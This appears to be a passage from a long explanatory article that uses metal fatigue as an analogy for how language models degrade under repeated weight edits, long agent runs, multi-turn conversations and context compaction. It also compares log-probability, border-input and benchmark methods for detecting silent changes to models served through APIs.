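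This can harm the model because its final internal state is the sum of contributions from every layer. Before editing, layer 8 of Llama 3 supplied about 1% of the combined size of these contributions. After the MEMIT edits it supplied almost 40%, and the five edited layers together supplied 85%. Their output then outweighs the rest, which helps the model produce the new facts, but other tasks may need information from the remaining layers. The team also found that edited models often gave the inserted facts probabilities above 0.9, while an unedited model gives known facts a probability of about 0.5. Their method, ENCORE, stops the search for v* as soon as the new fact becomes the most probable answer, and adds a penalty for moving the matrix far from its original values. Llama 3 kept its general abilities through 10,000 ENCORE edits.

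Like the length of a crack, the norm is a single number that users cannot see, and it grows with every edit as a crack grows with every load. It is much less useful for predicting failure, though. Gupta and colleagues found that norms also rise during ordinary further training, for example when Llama 2 learned from 20 billion tokens of Python code, without apparent harm. They suspect that this is safe because all the matrices grow together. The norm also has no known critical value. AlphaEdit only doubled the norm in Llama 3, but *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's general abilities still collapsed after about 8,000 edits.

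Their measurements of one matrix in GPT-J also show how irregular the growth can be:

| MEMIT edits | Norm | Growth over the last 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 106 | – |
| 2,000 | 5,590 | 5,485 |
| 4,000 | 8,650 | 3,060 |
| 6,000 | 13,012 | 4,362 |
| 8,000 | 13,872 | 859 |
| 10,000 | 20,947 | 7,075 |

Engineers can use the Paris law to predict a crack's growth from its present length, but nobody could have predicted the effect of the last 2,000 edits in this experiment from the first 8,000. Another experiment looks more like a growing crack. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much each batch of AlphaEdit edits changed the weights of a Llama 3 model, and found that the changes grew steadily larger.

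### Did anything change before the behaviour did?

An early warning requires a measurement that changes while the model still works. The January 2026 spectral study by Zhang and colleagues is the best place to look for one. They made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B in 20 rounds of 100, and tested its behaviour and weights after each round. The edits and the model's general abilities held up well until about round 10, then deteriorated quickly and were almost gone by round 20.

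To examine the weights, the team used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part detects one pattern v in the incoming activations and responds with one pattern u in the output. The number σ is the strength of the response. Most of the model's general ability depended on the strongest parts. When the team rebuilt the matrices using just enough of the strongest parts to make up 5% of the total strength, the model kept about 63% of its original performance. Adding random noise to the strongest parts sharply reduced performance, while adding the same amount to the weakest parts made little difference.

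The team tracked the strongest parts in two ways during the 20 rounds. One measure compared them as a group with the original matrix. It stayed near its starting value for a long time and dropped sharply only after about round 15. That would have been too late for a warning, because the behaviour had begun to fail some 500 edits earlier.

The other measure tracked individual patterns, which gradually rotated until they were almost at right angles to their original directions. This rotation could well have begun before round 10, but Zhang and colleagues did not test which came first. In a longer run with AlphaEdit, the similarity between the old and new patterns fell steadily over 10,000 edits and ended below 0.3. The collapse in that setting came after about 8,000 edits, so this measure might have given some warning. Testing that would require setting an alarm level in advance, then recording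 how many edits before the collapse the alarm goes off and how often it goes off in models that stay healthy.

Ordinary tests sometimes gave more warning. In the January 2024 experiments, Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL lost its ability to recognise paraphrases long before its MEMIT edits led to the general collapse. In the spectral study, too, the decline took about 1,000 edits, so testing the model after each round would have revealed the decline while it was still under way, whereas a cracked part gives no such warning.

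### Perplexity as a cheap test

Running a full set of benchmarks after every edit is slow. Yang and colleagues, in the *Butterfly Effect* study, proposed a much cheaper check based on log probabilities. They give the model some ordinary sentences and calculate its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

A model's perplexity is 2 if it gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 100 if it gives every token a probability of 0.01. A model that can no longer predict normal text has a very high perplexity.

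The team made 23 versions of each of three models, damaged to different degrees, with perplexities from normal to about 50,000. Versions with higher perplexity generally scored lower on tasks such as answering questions and completing passages. A sample of 50 sentences was enough to measure perplexity usefully. The intact models had perplexities between 37 and 68, and the worst single edits raised the perplexities of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to about 180,000. One model with a perplexity above 6,000 got a perfect score on an older check, which tests whether the answers to a few unrelated questions have changed.

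Yang and colleagues counted a model as collapsed when its perplexity passed 1,000. That threshold can identify a model that has already failed, but it is much too high for an early warning. After 107 ordinary MEMIT edits, Llama 2's perplexity had risen only from 37 to 100, but its score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, had already fallen from 18.6% to 1.2%. Comparing perplexity with the model's own baseline would have been more informative, since it had almost tripled. The experiments show that perplexity and performance change together, but not that perplexity changes first.

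### Editing without collapse

If edits do harm by disturbing the strongest parts of a matrix, keeping them away from those parts should help. Zhang and colleagues built a filter, REVIVE, that does this. It takes the change that any editing method computes, splits it into components according to the matrix's patterns u and v, and deletes every component that involves one of the strongest patterns. On Llama 3, this adds about 2% to the time MEMIT needs for an edit.

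With REVIVE, Llama 3 kept about 86% of its general performance on average after 10,000 edits, while plain MEMIT had reduced it almost to zero after 3,000. In GPT-J, the norm grew from 106 to 163 with REVIVE, compared with 20,947 without it. This is better evidence about the cause than the measurements alone, because the intervention prevented the collapse. It does not prove that the strongest parts are the whole explanation, because ENCORE also prevents the collapse and only limits how far the whole matrix moves.

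The team then continued to 20,000 edits. The results for MEMIT with REVIVE on Llama 3 show that some damage still accumulates:

| Measure | Before editing | After 10,000 edits | After 20,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact more probable than the old one | 7.0% | 95.6% | 91.9% |
| The same, with a reworded prompt | 9.4% | 84.6% | 79.7% |
| Related facts still correct | 89.7% | 62.2% | 56.9% |

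The model learned the new facts fairly well, but by the 10,000th edit its answers on more than a quarter of the related facts had changed for the worse. A developer who tested only the new facts would have missed this damage. The next 10,000 edits did much less additional harm, whereas a fatigue crack grows faster as it lengthens.

Ma and colleagues studied a group of methods in which early edits help later ones. For each new fact, these methods calculate the direction in which a layer's output must move. They then subtract the average direction over all edits so far and rescale the result, a step the team calls lifelong normalization. This removes the component that the edits share, so successive changes to the weights are nearly at right angles to each other and interfere less. The average becomes more accurate as edits accumulate. In one test, the second half of a series of edits went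 better when the team had made the first half beforehand than when they skipped it. Ma and colleagues also prove that the updates stay limited in size if the directions the method tracks change less and less over time. They could not check this condition directly, but their running estimates were consistent with it.

Their own version, StableEdit, left the general language scores of a Llama 3 model largely unchanged through 30,000 edits. In a test on facts from Wikipedia, its success rate on the edited facts was 81.2% after about 17,000 edits and 72.4% after 500,000. When they removed StableEdit's normalization step, the success rate on another model, Mistral 7B, fell from 78.9% to 39.1%. They describe this as a collapse, but the unedited model also scored 39.1%, so the edits had probably just failed to take effect. The comparison with older methods is more convincing, because MEMIT and AlphaEdit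 reduced Mistral 7B's score on this test to zero.

Model edits may have a counterpart to steel's fatigue limit. Whether a model collapses after 10,000 edits depends less on the number of edits than on how each one changes the weights.

A model can also produce its own updates. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read a passage, write notes on what follows from it and then train on those notes. They rewarded it for notes that improved its later answers. The share of questions it answered correctly without seeing the passage rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. When the model learned from many passages one after another, its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined but did not collapse completely.

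All of these experiments took place in research settings, mostly on open models with between one and eight billion weights, and larger models may respond differently. None of the studies describes a public AI service that its operator maintains through thousands of successive edits, and Zhang and colleagues say they intend their method only for controlled research. Operators can also supply new facts without changing the weights, for example by keeping them in a separate memory or placing them in the context.

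## Do long conversations and agent runs wear a system down?

Few operators edit a model's weights thousands of times, but every conversation adds text to the model's context. An AI agent, a model that works through a task step by step using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, may add hundreds of actions and results in a single run. Long runs fail more often than short ones. The system may be wearing down as it works, or a longer run may just have more chances to fail.

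### Wear or bad luck?

The hazard rate distinguishes these explanations. It is the chance that a run that has not failed yet will fail at the next step. In a cracked part, the hazard rate rises because each load cycle lengthens the crack. If nothing accumulates, the hazard rate stays the same.

Long runs can fail often even when the agent's chance of failing at each step (the hazard) stays constant. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the run, then a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, about 37% of 100-step runs and 13% of 200-step runs succeed.

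Engineers often describe a changing hazard with a Weibull curve, which gives the share of runs that have not failed after t steps:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The number s sets the time scale, and the shape parameter k determines how the hazard changes. It is constant if k = 1, rises if k is above 1, as in parts that wear out, and falls if k is below 1. With s = 100, three imaginary agents compare as follows:

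| k | Risk at step 10 | Risk at step 100 | Complete 50 steps | Complete 100 steps | Complete 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 52% | 37% | 22% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 2% | 78% | 37% | 2% |

A test that used only 100-step tasks would rate all three the same.

### The half-life of an agent

The best-known data on task length come from METR, a research organisation that ran agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and measured each task's length by how long it takes a person. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a model with a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fits these results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling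 the length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

The model also predicts that an agent reaches 80% success on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, reached 80% success on 15-minute tasks and had a half-life of 59 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports 80% lengths four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths. On a Weibull curve, those ratios imply a k of roughly 0.8 to 0.6.

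Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, explaining in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a new analysis of the METR data had found a k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for humans. Taken at face value, this means that agents become less likely to fail as they go on, the opposite of fatigue.

But a footnote in Ord's first paper had already described how a mix of easy and hard tasks could produce such a result. If half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half 10%, the average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so the surviving runs are mainly on easy tasks and their average risk is only 2.2%. The hazard seems to fall, although it has not changed in any task.

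Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a better curve fit cannot solve this problem. If tasks differ in difficulty, a fitted k of 0.6 means only that the true k is at least 0.6, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If the hazard is constant, two separate attempts at a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one attempt at a two-hour task is to succeed. If the hazard rises, the two short attempts are more likely to both succeed, because neither reaches the more dangerous second hour. Zhao made this comparison in two releases of METR's data, using only attempts made at different times. The results pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest agents in the older release, and for three of the five that allowed the comparison in the newer one. In a looser comparison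 that used all pairs of attempts, nine of the ten strongest agents in the newer release also showed signs of a rising hazard. Those signs disappeared for all nine when Zhao used only the tasks for which METR had timed people, and also when Zhao used only the tasks with estimated times.

The method also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. If long tasks are harder from the start, the hazard will seem to rise even if the agent does not degrade during a run.

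### What happens inside a run

Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, in which each result feeds into the next step. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains, each eight times in a 24-step version and eight times in a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model got all of those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs, but in only 573 of 800 long ones. In a further experiment, Zhao traced most of this effect to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. The assumption was wrong for this task, and it may be wrong for METR's tasks too.

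The hazard also rose during the long runs. If it had stayed constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps of a chain right would have been the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. The actual success rate was about 50 percentage points lower. When Zhao posed steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, the error rate returned to roughly the level of a short task, so the model could still do the later steps. The new task had shorter lists and also left out the model's reasoning about the first half, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of list length and earlier reasoning.

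*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) covers more models and more kinds of task, with 10,664 runs by nine mostly older models. In some tasks, the model had to track account balances or edit a string of letters, and in another, the agent used a tool to follow a hidden chain of links. The formula pⁿ fit the decline better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, and Mittal concludes that agents fail geometrically.

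The results for the chain of links fit that conclusion poorly. Qwen2.5-72B followed four links every time, eight links in 87% of runs and sixteen in 13%. If the hazard were constant, 87% at eight links would mean about 76% at sixteen. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% at eight links to 27% at sixteen, where a constant hazard would give 45%. Judging from the percentages, each figure probably comes from only about 15 runs, so chance could explain the gap for DeepSeek-V3 but probably not the one for Qwen2.5-72B.

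Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and takes this as a sign of a rising hazard. The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because one wrong account balance makes the later balances wrong too, so accuracy can fall even if the hazard is constant. For example, an agent with a constant 2% risk of making its first mistake at each step, and no ability to recover, would average about 90% accuracy in the first ten steps of a 30-step run and 60% in the last ten.

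### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A better test scores each step separately, even after an earlier one has gone wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) does this with a very easy task. The prompt lists words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, whether or not that total was right.

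Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, telling them to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on each turn fell as the conversation continued.

As such a conversation goes on, both the length of the context and the number of mistakes in it grow. To separate their effects, the team replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were close to perfect, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The team calls this self-conditioning. It probably happens because models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full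 of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

This resembles crack growth, in which existing damage speeds up further damage. The cause is clearer than in Mittal's data because the researchers inserted the mistakes themselves. But self-conditioning cannot explain the first mistake, which is enough to fail a task that allows none. Self-conditioning matters more in work where an agent can make some mistakes and carry on, such as a long programming session.

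The effect also disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. They were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many earlier answers were wrong, even if all of them were, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models that do not reason first, deleting old turns reduced the effect, and asking them to check their own work did not fully eliminate it. Self-conditioning may be less of a problem for newer models, since many of them reason before answering, but this experiment covered only one family of reasoning models.

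### Answering too early

In ordinary conversations, the first mistake often comes from a guess. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. For example, they split a math problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs into five messages, and only the last included the fact that some of them melt. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six types of task. Models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when they received the same information over several turns.

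The models often proposed a full solution before they had the necessary facts, and later relied on it too heavily. Their best attempts at a task became only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts widened a lot. The loss appeared even in two-turn conversations, which makes it more like the F-111's forging flaw, which was there from the start, than like metal damage that builds up over a long period.

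Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested how much a model's own earlier replies harm its performance by removing them from the context and keeping only the user's messages. This raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on 48 mathematical tasks from 69% to 90%. In much longer dialogues of 100 turns, accuracy with the full history collapsed within about twenty turns.

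Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models in these conversations misunderstand what the user wants rather than lose ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) note in *Found in Conversation* that even frontier models do worse over several turns. The researchers trained smaller models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, to respond to a gradually revealed task as they would to the complete instruction. The trained models reached 92 to 100% of their single-turn performance, which fits Liu and Zhu's explanation.

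### When the damage is in the files

The code an agent writes also remains after the conversation ends. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems that grow over three to eight stages each, for a total of 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new requirement and the code from the previous stage, but no record of the earlier conversation. One problem starts with a program that searches Python files and eventually requires it to handle six languages. An agent that ties its first version too closely to Python has to rewrite much of it later.

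To measure the state of the code, the team gave every function a weight:

weight = C × √L

C is the number of independent paths through the function, which grows with every "if" and every loop, and L is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines weighs 200. Ten smaller functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each also weigh 200 together, so a program with all eleven has an erosion of 50%. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or needlessly wordy.

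Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Code from 473 human-run projects was about half as eroded as the agents' code and deteriorated more slowly. None of the 15 models completed a whole problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. The agents' success rate on the core requirements fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last, while the cost of a stage more than doubled.

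Some of that decline may reflect harder requirements. A direct test would give an agent a clean version of the code at a late stage and see whether it did better, but the benchmark deliberately leaves each agent with its own code. Anyone can still measure the damage in the files, possibly before a feature fails. Prompts that asked for clean code lowered the starting levels of erosion and verbosity but did not slow their growth. Under the Paris law, by contrast, a crack that starts smaller also grows more slowly.

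### What compaction repairs and what it corrupts

Agents on long tasks eventually fill their context, and the context is then usually compacted, meaning summarised, which lowered Codex's accuracy each time it happened. Compaction makes room for more work, and a good summary could leave out the old mistakes that cause self-conditioning. But later steps depend on that summary, and the next compaction summarises it again, so an error or omission can persist.

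In Mittal's study, shortening the context made the odds of success fall faster as the number of steps grew. Each doubling of the number of steps reduced the odds by about 36% with the full history, and by about 50% with a shortened history and a brief record of the current state.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what goes wrong when an agent's context is compressed. The agent, based on the model MiniMax-M3, worked in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which it can look up lost information again. Summaries did no better than deleting the oldest messages, except under the tightest limit on context size, where the agent completed 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% with deletion. Under tighter limits, the agent was also more likely to solve a task in one run and fail it in the next.

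The team then restored the apps to their exact state at 590 compaction points and let the agent continue with either the recent messages intact or the summary. In 4,640 short continuations, the summary led to about 11 more blocked or failed actions per 100 at the first step. From the second step on, the agent also repeated more of its earlier actions. With very short summaries, it often failed to recognise that a task was finished. Many of the facts were still available, but the agent seemed not to know how far through the task it was.

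The team also used these comparisons to improve the summaries. Their method, TRACE, rewrites the summariser's instructions based on which summaries cause fewer blocked and repeated actions. A commentary, *TRACE and the Context Compression Instability Problem*, reports that the study's final scores on 168 tasks were 85.7% with the full context, 71.4% with the best existing compaction method and 77.1% with TRACE.

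*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports similar experiments with MiniMax-M3 and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Most compactions made the work slightly harder, but a small number caused most of the severe damage. An operator could therefore check the agent right after each compaction, before a bad summary has had much time to do harm.

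Starting a new session removes damage held in the context, including early guesses, accumulated mistakes and bad summaries. It would also have ended the Claude Code fault that kept discarding the model's reasoning. But eroded code stays in the files, and wrong notes stay in any memory that carries over between sessions. A commentary on Mittal's paper, also titled *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, describes work by Yoo and colleagues (2026) on agents that kept a memory for 8 to 200 sessions. They identified four ways such a memory can deteriorate, including repeated summarising and conflicts between stored entries.

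An agent restarted with an empty memory still needs some account of the work so far. In Zhao's experiment, the second half of the chain went well when run as a new task, but Zhao had supplied the correct intermediate result. If an agent passes its own wrong result to the next session, the error carries over.

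## Can fixed test inputs detect change, as ultrasonic pulses do?

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI learned of many faults in their systems from users' complaints. Inspectors of metal parts cannot wait for complaints, so they send a known signal into the part and study what comes back. The equivalent test for an AI system is to send it the same inputs repeatedly and compare its outputs with a baseline.

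### How an echo reveals a crack

In pulse-echo testing, the usual form of ultrasonic inspection, the inspector presses a probe against the metal, with gel or oil in between to let the sound through. A crystal in the probe turns an electrical pulse into a short burst of sound, typically at a few million vibrations per second. The same crystal then turns the returning echoes into a voltage.

Sound reflects wherever the material changes. The share of its energy that reflects depends on the impedance Z of each material, which is its density multiplied by the speed of sound in it:

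R = ((Z₂ − Z₁) / (Z₂ + Z₁))²

A boundary between aluminium and steel reflects about a fifth of an ultrasonic pulse's energy. An open crack in aluminium gives a strong echo because it contains air, and a boundary between aluminium and air reflects nearly all of the energy.

The delay of the echo gives the depth of the flaw. Sound travels through aluminium at about 6,300 metres per second, and the pulse travels to the flaw and back, so the depth is half the speed times the delay. In a plate 25 mm thick, the far surface returns an echo after about 8 microseconds. An extra echo after 4 microseconds comes from something about halfway down.

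The strength of the echo indicates the flaw's rough size, because a larger flaw reflects more of the beam. To convert echo strength into millimetres, inspectors use a calibration block, a piece of the same metal with holes of known width drilled to known depths. After setting up the instrument on the block, they can report that a flaw reflects as much sound as, for example, a 2 mm hole. The flaw may well be larger than that, since a rough or tilted crack returns less sound than a clean hole.

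The wavelength limits how small a flaw the inspector can find. At five million vibrations per second, the wavelength in aluminium is about 1.3 mm, and by a common rule of thumb the smallest detectable flaw is half that size. Doubling the frequency halves the limit, but the grains in the metal scatter short waves, which adds noise and shortens the range.

Whether ultrasound detects a crack also depends on the crack's direction. A crack that lies across the beam reflects the sound straight back, while one that runs along the beam presents only its edge and reflects little. That is how ultrasonic inspection could miss the forging crack in the F-111, and why inspectors often send sound in from several angles. Even then, they can miss a very tight crack, because sound passes through where its faces touch.

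### Reading a single token

The simplest AI equivalent of an ultrasonic pulse would be to ask a model the same question every day and check whether the answer changes. This works badly because answers vary partly at random and a slightly damaged model may still answer correctly.

The log probabilities behind an answer contain much more information than its words. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers that reveal log probabilities usually give them for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

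The values fluctuate even in an unchanged model. A server processes many users' requests together, and the mix slightly affects the calculation. Successive requests may also run on different chips. The method therefore takes several readings, averages the log probability of each token and computes the typical difference between the old and new averages:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

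Here aᵢ is the baseline average for token i, and bᵢ is the new average. Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.60 and −2.90 in the baseline and −0.53, −1.52 and −2.98 a week later. The absolute differences are 0.03, 0.08 and 0.08, so S is about 0.063. To check whether this is more than noise, the method pools all the readings, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates S, repeating the split many times. If only one random split in a thousand gives a value of 0.063 or more, the model has very probably changed.

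To find out how small a change they could detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which serves the same purpose as a calibration block. It makes 58 altered copies of a model, each with a known amount of change. Some copies are fine-tuned, or trained further on new examples, for 1 to 512 steps. Others have some weights removed or random noise added to their weights. The team applied the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights.

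Log probability tracking detected a single step of fine-tuning on one example and the removal of about one weight in a thousand. A test with 100 algebra questions detected removal as well only when about a sixteenth of the weights were missing, and a method that compares longer answers did so only when half were missing. Running the tests every hour for a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 would cost $332 for the algebra questions, $146 for the longer answers and 14 cents for log probability tracking. All three methods were less effective at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. In one model, a LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

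Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints, addresses where a provider serves a particular model. They took hourly readings for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

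These alarms were far less sensitive than the laboratory test. The team compared each day's readings with the previous day's and reported a change only if S was above 1, meaning that probabilities had typically moved by a factor of 2.7 or more. The change also had to clearly exceed the endpoint's normal variation. A single step of fine-tuning would almost certainly have gone unnoticed. So would a decline spread over several months, because the readings would barely differ from one day to the next. To catch slow change, a monitor has to compare new readings with the original baseline.

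### Inputs balanced between two answers

Most providers do not reveal log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI providers, Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 164 of 710 working endpoints. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), that is nearly as sensitive but needs only the output tokens. B3IT uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output.

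Before a model produces a token, it gives every possible token a score, z. With only two candidates, the probability of the first is

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)/T))

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Close to zero, the model almost always picks the token with the higher score. Suppose a very small change to the weights raises z₁ by 0.01. The effect on p₁ depends on the temperature and on how close the two scores were:

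| Temperature | Scores tied: before | Scores tied: after | First token ahead by 2: before | First token ahead by 2: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 52.5% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73.1% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% | ~100% | ~100% |

When two tokens are about equally likely, a small change makes one of them almost certain at a low temperature, and a few replies are enough to detect it. The same change has no visible effect if one token was already well ahead.

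Chauvin and colleagues prove that this holds in general. With two tokens, their formula for the signal-to-noise ratio of one reply reduces to

SNR² = p₁(1 − p₁)δ² / T²

where δ is the change in the gap between the scores. For tied tokens, p₁(1 − p₁) equals a quarter at any temperature, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. If one token is ahead, p₁(1 − p₁) shrinks much faster than T² does, and the signal disappears.

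Exact ties should be extremely rare, but computers round their numbers, and small fluctuations between requests can tip a near-tie either way. To find border inputs, the team sends a model many one-token prompts, three times each at temperature zero, and keeps those whose replies don't all start with the same token. The baseline is fifty replies to each of five such prompts, and a later check needs only three replies to each. If the model has changed, the ties tend to break, so each prompt gets the same token every time.

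When a model is still equally likely to give either of two replies to a prompt, three runs will all give the same reply a quarter of the time, so one prompt is not enough to detect a change. With five such prompts, every prompt would give three identical replies by chance only about once in a thousand checks.

The team tested B3IT on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models. Given one check of a changed model and one of an unchanged model, B3IT gave the changed model the higher reading about 90% of the time, and 87% of the time after a single step of fine-tuning. Guessing would score 50%. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year. The next best method that uses only the text scored 61% at the same cost.

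Chauvin and colleagues then looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after 1,000 prompts and on 76% after 2,000. The figure rose to 78% when they included endpoints that answer only after some reasoning. Border inputs for one model rarely work for another, so a monitor needs a new set for each model.

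In a separate trial, the team checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI, one of the providers, recorded one of these changes in its public change log. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion.

### Has the model become worse?

Users of that endpoint may well have received better answers afterward. B3IT and log probability tracking do not show whether a change is an improvement or damage. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably trivial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed. An ultrasonic echo may also come from a harmless bolt hole, but the inspector can use the echo's delay to locate its source and check a drawing of the part. A shift in log probabilities does not even show whether the cause lies in the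 weights, the software or the chips.

To find out whether a model has become worse, testers have to give it tasks with known answers. In September 2026, the blogger NinjaHawk began LiveNerf, a project to test the common suspicion that AI companies quietly weaken their models after launch (NinjaHawk, 2026, *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*). The project started with 2,336 questions from public tests in science, mathematics and other subjects. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 attempted each question four times. It got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong, and NinjaHawk kept 78 that it sometimes got right. The reasoning is much the same as for border inputs, because a small change in ability has the largest effect where the outcome is uncertain.

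Opus 5.5 answered 58.4% of these questions correctly in the first ten days, 59.2% in the second ten and 57.1% in the third. Neither later score differed from the first by a statistically significant amount. LiveNerf can reliably detect only a change of at least about 6.6 percentage points over ten days, or roughly five more wrong answers a day. The test is more sensitive than that threshold suggests, because five more wrong answers would lower the score on the full set by only 0.2 points if the other 2,258 questions were unaffected.

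NinjaHawk also tried out the test on deliberate changes:

| Change | Accuracy, in percentage points | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort | −4.2 ± 3.9 | −26% |
| Low instead of high reasoning effort | −8.3 ± 4.5 | −62% |
| Older Opus 5 instead of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 | −23% |

In this trial, accuracy on the test did not reliably distinguish Opus 5.5 from its predecessor. Answer length distinguished them much more clearly, but it has the same weakness as log probabilities, because a shorter answer may be just as good.

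Choosing uncertain questions can select faulty ones, because a fault in a question can make a model's answers inconsistent. NinjaHawk reviewed 80 such uncertain questions and found that eight had answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 were ambiguous. A better model may lose points on a faulty question, but NinjaHawk left the set unchanged because replacing questions halfway through would have spoiled the comparison.

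*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tracks more everyday abilities. It has about a hundred pass-or-fail tasks in 11 groups, such as naming a bird in a photo, counting the clothes in a wardrobe or decoding a word. A complete run costs about $50. It tests most models daily and the more expensive ones less often. Between 17 and 31 August 2026, scores varied enough from day to day to change the ranking, but no model's score consistently rose or fell.

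Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that these movements may reflect models getting better and worse after release, but chance could explain much of the movement. A model with a 70% chance of passing each of 100 tasks would typically score 4.6 points above or below its average on a given day, though the variation is smaller if the model always passes some tasks and always fails others.

In an earlier trial run, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol dipped slightly between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had altered the model after release. The test may not have detected this change, though, because the score on 26 July was the model's highest so far, and chance alone would usually make the next score lower.

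GardenBench also requires answers in an exact format. It counts a correct answer as a failure if the model adds an explanation, as Anthropic's models often did. If an update made a model add explanations more often, its score would fall without any loss of ability.

| Method | What it reads | Smallest change it can detect | Can it show that a model got worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | One step of fine-tuning | No |
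| B3IT | First token of each reply | One step of fine-tuning, somewhat less reliably | No |
| LiveNerf | Answers to 78 exam questions | About 6.6 points over ten days | Yes, for such questions |
| GardenBench | About 100 everyday tasks | Not established | Yes, for such tasks |

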